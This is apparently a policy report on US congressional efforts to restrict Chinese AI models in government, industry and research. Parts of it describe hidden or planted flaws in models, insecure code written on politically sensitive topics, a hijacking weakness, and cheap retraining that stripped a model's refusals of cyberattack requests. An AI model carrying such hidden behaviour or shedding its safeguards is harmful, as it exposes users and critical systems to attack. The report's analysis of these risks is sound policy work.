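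The committees called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". They had chosen at least two of the companies because their use of Chinese models was already public, so the cases cannot show how common such use is. The committees also had two broader figures, but neither measures this well. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading website for open models over the preceding year, but people do not necessarily use the models they download. In August 2026, 60 percent of the text that American customers of OpenRouter sent for processing went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This probably overstates the share in the whole economy, because OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, but it also leaves out companies that run models on their own servers.

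In *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, a commentary for Lawfare, Uren (2026) noted that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but that the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open-weight model itself. Airbnb, for example, pays Alibaba nothing but still has to pay for American servers.

### Data and hidden behaviour

The cases offer little evidence that these companies are sending Americans' data to China. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk, according to IANS.

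A Chinese model running on an American server could still behave in ways its users do not expect. The committees cited independent researchers who had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A programmer building a website for a Tibetan charity, for example, might get a login page that is easier to break into. The finding is a reason to check the code, but it does not show that anyone planted the flaw, since training a model to avoid a subject could also make its work on that subject worse.

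The committees go further and warn of behaviour that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren called this part of the report "a bit handwavy". He thought any AI system could have such behaviour and that organisations should guard against it wherever a model came from.

Uren is right that the committees have publicly presented little direct evidence of hidden behaviour. But a Chinese developer, unlike an American one, answers to a government that could order it to plant a flaw and has a motive to do so. This difference justifies more testing of Chinese models in a power station than in a delivery app, but we cannot infer from it how likely such a flaw is.

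DoorDash told the committees that it protects itself with several overlapping safeguards. It treats all model inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It checks each model file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also allows only secure file formats, because some older ones can run a hidden program when an engineer opens the file.

The hash would reveal that a criminal had tampered with a copy of Qwen on its way to DoorDash, but not that Alibaba had trained the original to misbehave. To protect against that, DoorDash has to limit what the model can do. For example, its other software can block a model that sorts restaurant menus from opening payroll records.

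DoorDash, which took these precautions, is apparently an exception to a prediction by Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies and utilities "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. A small water utility, however, may have nobody who could take the same precautions.

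### Bans and an AI bill of materials

The committees made 12 recommendations. They proposed barring Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, with a narrow waiver process, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying Chinese models, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These bans would extend an existing order that keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems.

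The bans would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests, but they could matter more to Cursor. If an aerospace contractor's programmers used Cursor's Composer 2 to write software for the Pentagon, they would presumably be using a Chinese-derived model to perform a federal contract. SpaceX is a large federal contractor, which gives it another reason to replace Kimi.

None of these bans can work if buyers do not know which model they have. The committees therefore proposed a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials. The latter idea comes from software security, where a bill of materials lists a product's components so that customers can check for a faulty one. When the public learned in December 2021 of a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component inside thousands of products, many companies spent weeks finding out which of their systems contained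 it.

An AI bill of materials would do the same for models. The entry for Composer 2 might name Kimi K2.5 as the base model and Moonshot as its developer, and describe Anysphere's further training. If researchers later found that Kimi K2.5 wrote unsafe code in certain circumstances, a bank whose programmers used Cursor could check its lists and learn the same day that it was affected.

The ingredient list depends on the seller's honesty, because anyone can rename a model file. It also needs a definition of "ingredient". Suppose an American developer trains a new model on Qwen's answers without using Qwen's weights. Counting Qwen as an ingredient would mean that a great many models should also list ChatGPT. If Qwen is not counted, the new model could evade the same political questions as Qwen while its label showed no Chinese component.

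Even so, this seems the best-supported recommendation. Cursor's customers did not know what they were using, and better disclosure would help them whether or not Chinese models turn out to be dangerous. The US-China Commission had asked for fuller disclosure two days earlier.

### Dependence and an American alternative

The chairmen opened their report by comparing Chinese models to the telecoms equipment that small American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE. The equipment was cheap and it worked, but Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect the problem to be worse with AI, because a company can copy, change and rename a model, and the copies are far harder to trace than radios on a tower.

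The House investigators are right about tracing, but their own evidence suggests that replacing a model is often easy. DoorDash told them it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though it expected to need up to six months for one model embedded in a larger system. By contrast, a carrier replacing Huawei equipment had to buy new radios and send people up towers to install them.

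Beijing also has less leverage over a company that has already downloaded a model. The chairmen noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb would lose access to future versions of Qwen but would still have the present one. A supplier that sells only online access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, can cut off a customer immediately. Microsoft (2026) made a similar point that summer in an industry letter on open-weight models, arguing that customers who use them can be sure of not being locked in to one provider.

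A slower kind of dependence is more plausible. If Chinese companies can sell at a loss with state support, American developers may stop making open-weight models, and in five years there might be nothing to switch to. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest independent comparison the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Uren thought this economic danger was bigger than the security risks, and that the report offered one great idea for dealing with it.

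The committees proposed a national initiative for American open-weight models. The government would give developers computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would buy the resulting models. The committees also suggested a prize competition and lawful access to leading American models for training. That access would permit American developers to do something close to what the Select Committee wants to treat as espionage when Chinese companies do it. Uren joked that lobbyists at OpenAI and Anthropic would be furious.

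A more serious difficulty is that DeepSeek's engineers could also download the resulting models. If an American developer trained one on Claude's answers and published it, DeepSeek could lawfully obtain some of Claude's abilities for free. The initiative would make American companies less dependent on China, but it would also weaken the controls on distillation that the Select Committee proposed in April. Members who back both would have to decide how capable a free American model should be allowed to be.

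Other critics had doubted the security case before the report came out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argued that supporters of restrictions on Chinese models usually cited national security threats with "little to no supporting evidence". It compared such restrictions to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blamed for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese carmakers took over markets elsewhere. An August commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, opposed a ban on Chinese models but called the threats real. The commentary found it striking that an industry letter defending open-weight models did not mention China at all.

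None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. The report has less political backing than the earlier DeepSeek report, which Moolenaar presented with the committee's senior Democrat. Only the two Republican chairmen signed the foreword, so the report does not commit the Democrats, who will control the House from January, to any of the 12 recommendations.

### Dangerous models that anyone can download

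The best-documented danger in the joint report is the ability of Chinese AI to develop cyberattacks, which has little to do with Airbnb or DoorDash. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could turn a software flaw into a complete, working attack without human help. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that its makers had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST, the federal standards institute, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

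Zhipu had trained the model to refuse such requests, and at first it refused about 95 percent of them. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees reported that retraining cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Zhipu cannot prevent such retraining or recall the copies people have downloaded.

The chairmen concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cyber operations. The gap in their own example is five months, which is hardly different. The more important change is in who has the ability. In April one American company had it and kept it from the public, and by September a teenager with $4,400 could have had it too.

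The House Homeland Security Committee also described attacks in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of harm than anything the committees found at the three American companies. But forbidding South Korean banks to use DeepSeek would not have prevented the attacks, because it was the attacker who used it. An American ban on using Chinese models would not prevent such attacks either, for the same reason. The committees' proposals to share information about threats and strengthen defences would address this danger much better, as would an agreement among developers not to publish the weights of models this capable.

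China shares this danger. A criminal in Manila could use Zhipu's model against a bank in Shenzhen as easily as against one in Seoul, and Chinese hospitals and power companies run software with the same kinds of flaws. An American open-weight model of equal ability would create the same problem, since a few thousand dollars of computing would remove its safeguards too.

Neither report treats the danger this way. In April the Select Committee focused on how China acquires AI abilities and what its army and intelligence services might do with them. In November the chairmen presented free cyber tools as a danger that Chinese developers posed to other countries. One of their five groups of recommendations covers setting durable rules and working with allies. They also cited South Korea as an early warning for Americans.

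Beijing may already be moving towards limits on open-weight models for its own reasons. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that both governments had signalled plans to rein in these models and that China was apparently weighing export restrictions that would cover them. The chairmen mentioned such restrictions only as a way for Beijing to put pressure on American customers. But they could also have kept Zhipu's model from reaching foreign criminals, and American officials might have good reason to ask Beijing for them.

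## Bills to bar Chinese AI from government use

On 6 February 2025, less than three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, two members of the House introduced a bill to ban the company's chatbot from federal devices. Congress has since banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon's systems, and the Department of Homeland Security has banned it from civilian agencies. These bans mostly do not cover other Chinese developers. For example, none of them prevents the Forest Service from running Alibaba's Qwen, and the bills that might do so have not passed.

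### Treating DeepSeek like TikTok

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, sponsored the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*, they cited research linking DeepSeek's code to China Mobile.

The bills were modeled on the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a spending law. It gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget 60 days to write standards for removing TikTok from federal devices, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Contractors must also comply, and procurement guidance from the Department of Homeland Security describes the ban as covering both government and contractor technology.

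A ban written for an app suits TikTok because the app is useless without the company's servers. It also suits DeepSeek's app, but it could fail to cover DeepSeek's downloadable model weights.

Many agencies had blocked DeepSeek before LaHood and Gottheimer introduced their bill. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. In FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*, a Transportation Department official said the department had blocked the service on 30 January but had trouble at first finding all of its web addresses. The Agriculture Department counted one attempt to reach DeepSeek between January and late June. Texas was the first state to restrict DeepSeek, followed by New York on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February,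 according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

A statute would have made these blocks uniform and harder for later officials to lift. It would probably have changed little in federal employees' daily work, since few of them seem to have wanted to use DeepSeek.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

A ban on one company also doesn't cover other companies. On 25 June 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, the Select Committee's senior Republican and Democrat, proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), which would create a list of AI from hostile countries. LaHood and the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres joined them. The same day, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), which has the same wording.

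Under the bill, the Federal Acquisition Security Council would compile the list. The Council is an interagency body that can recommend keeping risky suppliers out of federal purchasing. It would have 60 days after the president signed the bill to list all AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". Agencies would have 90 days after the signing to review their use of the listed products. OMB would have 180 days to publish the list, so contractors might not see it until three months after the agencies' review deadline. The Council would then update the list at least every 180 days.

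The No Adversarial AI Act only requires the head of each agency to "review and consider" excluding and removing Chinese-controlled AI products. An agency head who considered the matter and decided to keep DeepSeek would apparently have complied. Press accounts made the bill sound stricter. The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI* describes it as prohibiting agencies from acquiring or using these products without an exception.

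The bill allows exceptions where an agency head finds that using a listed product is necessary for one of these purposes:

- scientifically valid research;
- evaluation, training, testing or analysis;
- counterterrorism or counterintelligence;
- avoiding harm to mission-critical functions.

For an exception, the agency head must give written notice to OMB and to one oversight committee in each chamber. Neither Congress nor OMB could veto the exception, though MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* described the requirement as getting their approval. The exceptions are also odd if agencies need not remove anything. Perhaps the sponsors meant to write a ban and weakened one sentence without adjusting the rest.

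A more serious drafting problem is that DeepSeek might not belong on the list. The bill defines "foreign adversary" by reference to another law, which covers the countries of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while DeepSeek is a private company. The bill's separate term for companies, "foreign adversary entity", does not appear in the instruction to the Council. The definitions also formally apply only to the section on what agencies must do, so the Council would have no definition to use. That section refers to a "covered foreign adversary entity", but the bill does not explain what "covered" adds.

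The sponsors plainly meant to include DeepSeek, their main example, and the Council would probably read the bill that way. But the mistake could matter when a company tries to get a product removed from the list. The product's owner must certify, with supporting information, that a foreign adversary did not produce or develop it, and the Council must review the evidence and agree. DeepSeek could argue that it only has to show it is not the Chinese state.

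The definition of a foreign adversary entity covers companies based in or organised under the laws of an adversary country, anyone under their direction or control, and any company in which they together own at least 20 percent. An American start-up in which one Shanghai fund held 12 percent and another held 9 percent would count, even if Americans wrote all its code. A company that moved from Beijing to Singapore might not count if Chinese investors held less than 20 percent and nobody in China controlled it.

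Neither version of the bill had advanced past introduction by January 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *No Adversarial AI Act of 2025* (2025). Both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

Gottheimer, who had earlier proposed banning an app, introduced the CHINA FIREWALL Act with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would bar all Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It went to the House Oversight Committee and will expire on the same day as the other bills if nobody acts.

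### What is binding now

Lawfare noted that most successful federal AI legislation since ChatGPT has passed as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The limits on DeepSeek did too. The House approved the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 by 312 to 112 on 10 December 2025, and the Senate approved it by 77 to 20 a week later. Trump signed it on 18 December, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

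Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Pentagon had 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer High-Flyer from its systems and devices. The ban also covers AI from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. Contractors may not use any of this AI on Pentagon contracts. The secretary of defense can waive the ban case by case, for roughly the same purposes as in the No Adversarial AI Act, but must then take steps to reduce the risk.

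For other Chinese developers, Congress required the secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance to remove their AI if he determined that it posed a national security risk. Any such guidance would also bind contractors. Under the enacted wording, Qwen is therefore banned at the Pentagon only if the secretary decides to ban it. Several summaries miss this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, for example, describes the section as a general prohibition on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

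Congress dealt with the intelligence agencies separately. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* (AGORA) required the director of national intelligence to write standards within 60 days for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the agencies' national security systems. The wording closely follows that of the TikTok law, and it probably doesn't cover downloaded model weights.

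Restrictions reached civilian agencies last, when Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, signed an order on 24 July 2026 telling them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June.) He did not need a new law, because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 already allows the Federal Acquisition Security Council to recommend an exclusion to the secretary of homeland security for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military, or the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* describes the first order under the act, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2025 against the software company Acronis.

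The order is much stricter than the No Adversarial AI Act would be, since agencies must remove DeepSeek, not just consider removing it. But it names only one developer. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) also notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

The public learned of the order only on 19 October, almost three months after it took effect, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies must apply in writing to the cybersecurity agency CISA for an exception. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that requests were due within 60 days of the order, which would have been 22 September. CyberScoop understood the rule as requiring 60 days' notice. If ExecutiveGov is right, an agency that finds DeepSeek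 in one of its systems next spring would be too late to request an exception.

Congress could widen these bans through the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which it had not finished as of early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported that the committee approved its version by 44 to 12 on 4 June. In the Senate, Democrats who objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost blocked debate on 14 July, when the vote to proceed was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. The full House passed its bill on 22 July, by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, or by 216 to 212 according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

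Staff from the two chambers have been negotiating since September without a Senate-passed bill, according to Legal 500, and in early December Eastland expected the final text within days. MeriTalk's summary of the House bill mentions a programme for reporting failures in the Pentagon's AI systems but no wider ban on Chinese models. The summary could have left out such a ban, or negotiators could still add one. However, Moolenaar and Garbarino did not publish their call for a ban on all Chinese models in federal systems until 20 November, which left very little time to include it.

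### Four cases

An Agriculture Department official who used DeepSeek's app on her work phone to summarise a report on wheat prices would already be violating the Homeland Security order. The No Adversarial AI Act would add only a requirement that her department consider a ban it already has. If she photographed the report with her own phone and uploaded it, the data would still reach China, but the order would not apply because it covers only the agency's systems. Other rules on handling government documents may stop her, but the Act probably would not, because it does not mention personal devices.

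If the Geological Survey downloaded R1's weights and ran them on a server with no internet connection to sort earthquake reports, no data could reach Hangzhou. The No Adversarial AI Act applies to AI "provided by" an adversary entity, and it is unclear who has provided a model that an American agency downloads from an American website. The Homeland Security order, however, covers DeepSeek's products in general, so the Survey would presumably have to delete the weights.

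Most of Mullin's reasons don't fit this case, because they concern data that DeepSeek collects on its own servers. He also warned that the models might contain malware or other security flaws. That could justify banning an offline copy, but the research he cited had found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The hijacking weakness that government testers found in 2025 would have been better evidence. If the Survey used Qwen instead of R1, neither the order nor the NDAA would apply.

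The hardest case for the No Adversarial AI Act is a contractor's product built by retraining a Chinese model, such as a claims-processing assistant that a Virginia company sells to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company is American, so it is not a foreign adversary entity, and the bill does not specify whether a retrained model still counts as the Chinese developer's AI. If it does not, anyone could evade the ban with a few days of extra training, but if it does, officials need to decide how much change makes a model new.

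Under the Homeland Security order, the answer depends on the base model. Agencies must remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which includes an assistant built on R1 but not one built on Kimi. The order does not make clear what an implementation is. The term surely covers retrained weights, but it might also cover an American model that learned from R1's answers, or a program whose author used DeepSeek to write some of the code. The purchasing part of the order names only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. Read literally, the order might allow an agency to buy the Virginia company's assistant and then require the agency to remove it at once.

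In The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein explains that companies with the relevant clause in their civilian contracts must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek. If they find any, they have three business days to report it. The inquiry is difficult for companies that, like Cursor's customers, do not know what is inside the tools they buy.

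Pentagon contractors also face doubts about what is banned. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) points to the ban on "successor" AI and on AI from companies that High-Flyer "supported", two terms whose scope is unclear. The firm expects that contractors will have to certify their compliance. A contractor that certified wrongly could be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to get paid.

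The No Adversarial AI Act has an exception for testing that would let a government laboratory find out whether a new Chinese model could help someone build a biological weapon. Everyone involved in these bills presumably wants to allow such tests, since American officials need to study dangers to warn of them. The head of the agency would still have to find the test necessary and notify OMB and Congress, and the bill leaves open whether one notice could cover a whole testing programme. If each model needs its own notice, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI could spend as long on the paperwork as on a quick evaluation.

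The same exception may also be too broad. It covers "training" as well as testing, but does not specify whether that means training staff or training models. An agency might therefore justify continuing to use Qwen by claiming to be training the model.

The Homeland Security order already affects CAISI's testing of DeepSeek. Published accounts of the order mention no automatic exemption for testing, only exceptions that an agency must request and justify by its mission or the national interest. CAISI should have no trouble doing so, but if requests did close on 22 September, it is unclear how it would get permission to test a DeepSeek model released afterwards. The NDAA handles this better for the intelligence agencies by requiring their standards to include an exception for research from the start.

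### A list or a test?

Supporters of a list by country of origin worry about who controls the developer. Krishnamoorthi argued that Chinese and Russian AI should not be "entrusted with government data", and Scott argued that using it would expose the government to Beijing's influence. This argument seems right for DeepSeek's app, because no test of the app can rule out Chinese officials later demanding its users' data.

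A list is also quick to use, since purchasing officers who cannot test a model for hidden flaws can still look up a name. Bans on single companies come too late. Mullin signed his order 18 months after DeepSeek released R1, and by then Qwen, Kimi and GLM had become serious alternatives. With a list based on origin, the Council could add a new Chinese developer at its next update without first having to show that the company was dangerous.

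The Institute for Law & AI compares the DeepSeek ban in the NDAA to the law that effectively barred Huawei and ZTE equipment from government in 2019. This comparison, like the House chairmen's, fits DeepSeek's app better than downloaded model weights, which the company cannot switch off.

CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 showed that a downloaded model's origin is a poor guide to its quality. The No Adversarial AI Act would treat the two models alike, and it would not address an American or French model with the same weakness as DeepSeek's. CyberScoop noted that some of the privacy concerns in Mullin's order could also apply to American models. Yeni Şafak reported that the two House committees that examined Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash did not establish that the companies' Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak.

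Supporters of a list can reply that tests may miss a hidden flaw. That is a better argument for keeping Chinese models out of critical systems than for banning a tool that sorts earthquake reports, because a flaw in that tool could do little damage.

Congress has already ordered some of the work that a testing system would need. In the same NDAA that banned DeepSeek, it told the Pentagon to form a team to write department-wide guidelines for evaluating AI models, including their performance, documentation and security. According to Freshfields, the department must also develop a security framework that covers tampering and poisoned training data, which a developer might use to plant a hidden flaw. These rules could apply to a model from any country.

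Gottheimer wants both a ban and tests. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November 2026 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers of powerful models to let the National Security Agency examine them before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would also have to hand over information about how they trained the model. A Beijing laboratory would be unlikely to do that for an American spy agency, which may be a reason to treat its models differently. But the government can download and test an open-weight model without its developer's help, as CAISI has done several times.

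A ban on Chinese models would place little burden on most federal offices. They can buy American models, and the Agriculture Department's single recorded attempt to use DeepSeek does not suggest much unmet demand. The burden would fall mainly on contractors, who have to trace what is in their software, and on government researchers, who need to study the banned models. Clear rules on derivative models and a standing exemption for testing would remove much of that burden, but the No Adversarial AI Act includes neither.

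It also does not use the test results. The Council can remove a product from the list only if the product did not come from a foreign adversary, so a Chinese model would stay on the list even if it passed every government test.

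## Bills to end AI research ties with China

On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would forbid Americans to do AI research with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. It was much broader than the bill LaHood and Gottheimer introduced eight days later to remove DeepSeek from federal devices. Hawley's bill has not advanced, and Congress has since mostly debated the narrower question of whether scientists who work with Chinese institutions should still receive federal money.

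### The Hawley bill

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed in China, or exporting any to China, from 180 days after enactment. Americans could not intentionally do AI research in China or with a Chinese organisation, or transfer information about AI research directly to or from one. A year after enactment, they could no longer own or lend to certain Chinese organisations that work on AI.

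The investment ban is the narrowest, covering only organisations that help the Chinese army use civilian technology, develop surveillance or are implicated in human rights abuses. The research ban has no such condition. An American pension fund could therefore keep its shares in a Shenzhen company that makes AI software for dentists and does none of these things, but an American professor could not help the company improve the software.

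Hawley's definition of AI is also broad. It includes any "system, software, or process that uses computation" to make or aid decisions or to collect data. A spreadsheet that ranks patients by urgency would qualify, and so would the software in most earthquake sensors.

A university that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million and would lose its federal grants and contracts. An individual could be fined up to $1 million. Both would be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The bill also makes the offence an "aggravated felony" under immigration law, which allows the government to deport a non-citizen for it. A Chinese-born professor with a green card could thus be deported over a joint paper for which an American colleague would be fined.

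Anyone who wilfully broke the trade ban would face the criminal penalties in existing export control law, which go up to 20 years in prison. The research ban carries no prison term.

Critics objected that Hawley's import ban could make downloading DeepSeek a crime. Import laws usually concern goods arriving at a port, but the ban covers software and copyrighted work that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, so it would probably apply to downloads. The Commerce Department could settle the point in the regulations it would have to write. The bill also has no exception for testing. Read literally, it would have barred CAISI's government testers from downloading the DeepSeek models in which they found the hijacking weakness.

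The objection about open publication is somewhat weaker. The research ban covers only information passed "directly", which probably excludes a paper on a public website. But the export ban does not contain that word, and it could cover a paper because a paper is a copyrighted work. The Commerce Department could exempt published research, as it does now, but the bill does not require it to.

In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, Senator Hawley's office presented his bill as a response to DeepSeek and a way of "cutting China off from American ingenuity". Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, replied that the bill risked stifling innovation and harming the technical dominance it was supposed to protect. The bill might, for example, have made American developers the only ones in the world who could not lawfully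 use the weights of DeepSeek's R1.

By July 2026 the bill had no cosponsors or amendments, according to the bill tracker LegiScan, and was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Like the other pending bills, it will expire on 3 January 2027.

### The SAFE Research Act

Moolenaar got much further by targeting scientists' funding. In August 2025 he offered the SAFE Research Act as an amendment to the House's NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The act covers all science and engineering, not only AI.

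The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would bar federal agencies from funding a university researcher if the researcher or a collaborator had been affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years. Collaborators include co-authors, grant partners and former doctoral students. An entity is hostile if it appears on any of a dozen government lists, takes part in certain Chinese programmes for recruiting scientists, or is subject to Beijing's influence and supports functions such as military modernisation, censorship or the development of critical technologies.

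Suppose a computer scientist in Illinois wrote a paper on robot vision in 2024 with an engineer at Beihang, a Beijing university with close ties to the Chinese army. Under Moolenaar's text, she would be ineligible for a National Science Foundation grant if she applied in 2027. The text would exempt affiliations that ended within 90 days of enactment, but the affiliation here is her co-author's job, which she cannot end.

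Applicants would also have to disclose five years of gifts, conferences and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, apparently including family visits. For five years after a grant ended, they would need written permission to share unpublished results with a hostile entity. Agency heads could waive the funding bans for reasons of national security. A separate rule would cut off all Pentagon money to a university that had a research or teaching agreement with a hostile entity.

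Moolenaar based the act on his committee's investigations of Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners, joint institutes tied to the Chinese military, and federal money for Chinese graduate students. He said American universities "should never be a pipeline for the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions" (Zhang, 2025, *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties*).

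Universities were the main opponents. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) wrote that the definitions would cover an agreement with any university in China. The text is not quite that broad, because a university has to be on a list, join a recruitment programme or support one of the named functions. But a university that does serious engineering probably develops some "critical technology", so the associations were close to right about most research universities. They also complained that no committee had debated the act.

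According to BioCentury (2025), the act would bar work such as a study published the week before the House vote, in which the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analysed 8,575 tumours to find new targets for immunotherapy. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that the act would punish teaching relationships that Congress had deliberately exempted in the CHIPS Act of 2022. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the act, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). In its own letter, the forum warned that officials might enforce such broad rules arbitrarily and that scientists of Chinese descent would suffer most.

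The House passed its version of the NDAA, which included the SAFE Research Act, by 231 to 196 on 10 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The Senate's version did not include the act, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December, McKenzie (2025) reported in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Highlights* listed the removal of the "so-called SAFE Research Act" among the improvements to the bill.

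Congress instead extended a narrower rule that APLU and AAU (2025) had asked it to keep. The rule bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research done with a university on its "1286 list" of foreign institutions of concern, unless an official grants a waiver. It applies to individual projects, so the Illinois scientist's old paper would not by itself disqualify her.

Moolenaar tried again in May 2026, with Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) has no five-year lookback and no general definition of hostility. It would bar recipients of federal research money from using it to collaborate with anyone on the government's restricted lists, or with an individual "associated with" them, a term the bill does not define. The scientist could presumably write another paper with Beihang if a private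 foundation paid for it. Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) that the bill would turn the administration's actions into law. The House referred the bill to the Science Committee.

Those actions may matter more than either of his bills. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a policy much like the new bill, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. The Pentagon added prominent civilian universities to the 1286 list the same month, and in August it gave 30 American universities two weeks to audit their foreign partnerships (Mondaq, *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report*, 2026). The American Council on Education objected that the Pentagon had implied wrongdoing without evidence. By October universities had ended more than 80 collaborations, according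 to the Select Committee's *Moolenaar: Pentagon Research Security Audits Protect U.S. Technological Dominance* (2026). Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reported that universities risked losing federal funding if they refused to review their ties.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 that would write the Pentagon's research security programme into permanent law, according to the Association of American Universities.

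### The Wolf Amendment

Congress has restricted scientific ties with China through spending laws before. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, had a clause added to NASA's budget that bars the agency from cooperating bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies, or hosting official Chinese visitors. The clause also applies to the White House's science office, which works on AI policy. It lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, so Congress keeps renewing it.

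NASA can get an exception by certifying, after consulting the FBI, that an activity poses no risk of giving China technology or data that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that nobody will knowingly deal with Chinese officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights abuses. It then sends the certification to Congress. In 2023, for example, NASA used this procedure to let scientists it funds apply to study Moon rocks collected by a Chinese probe.

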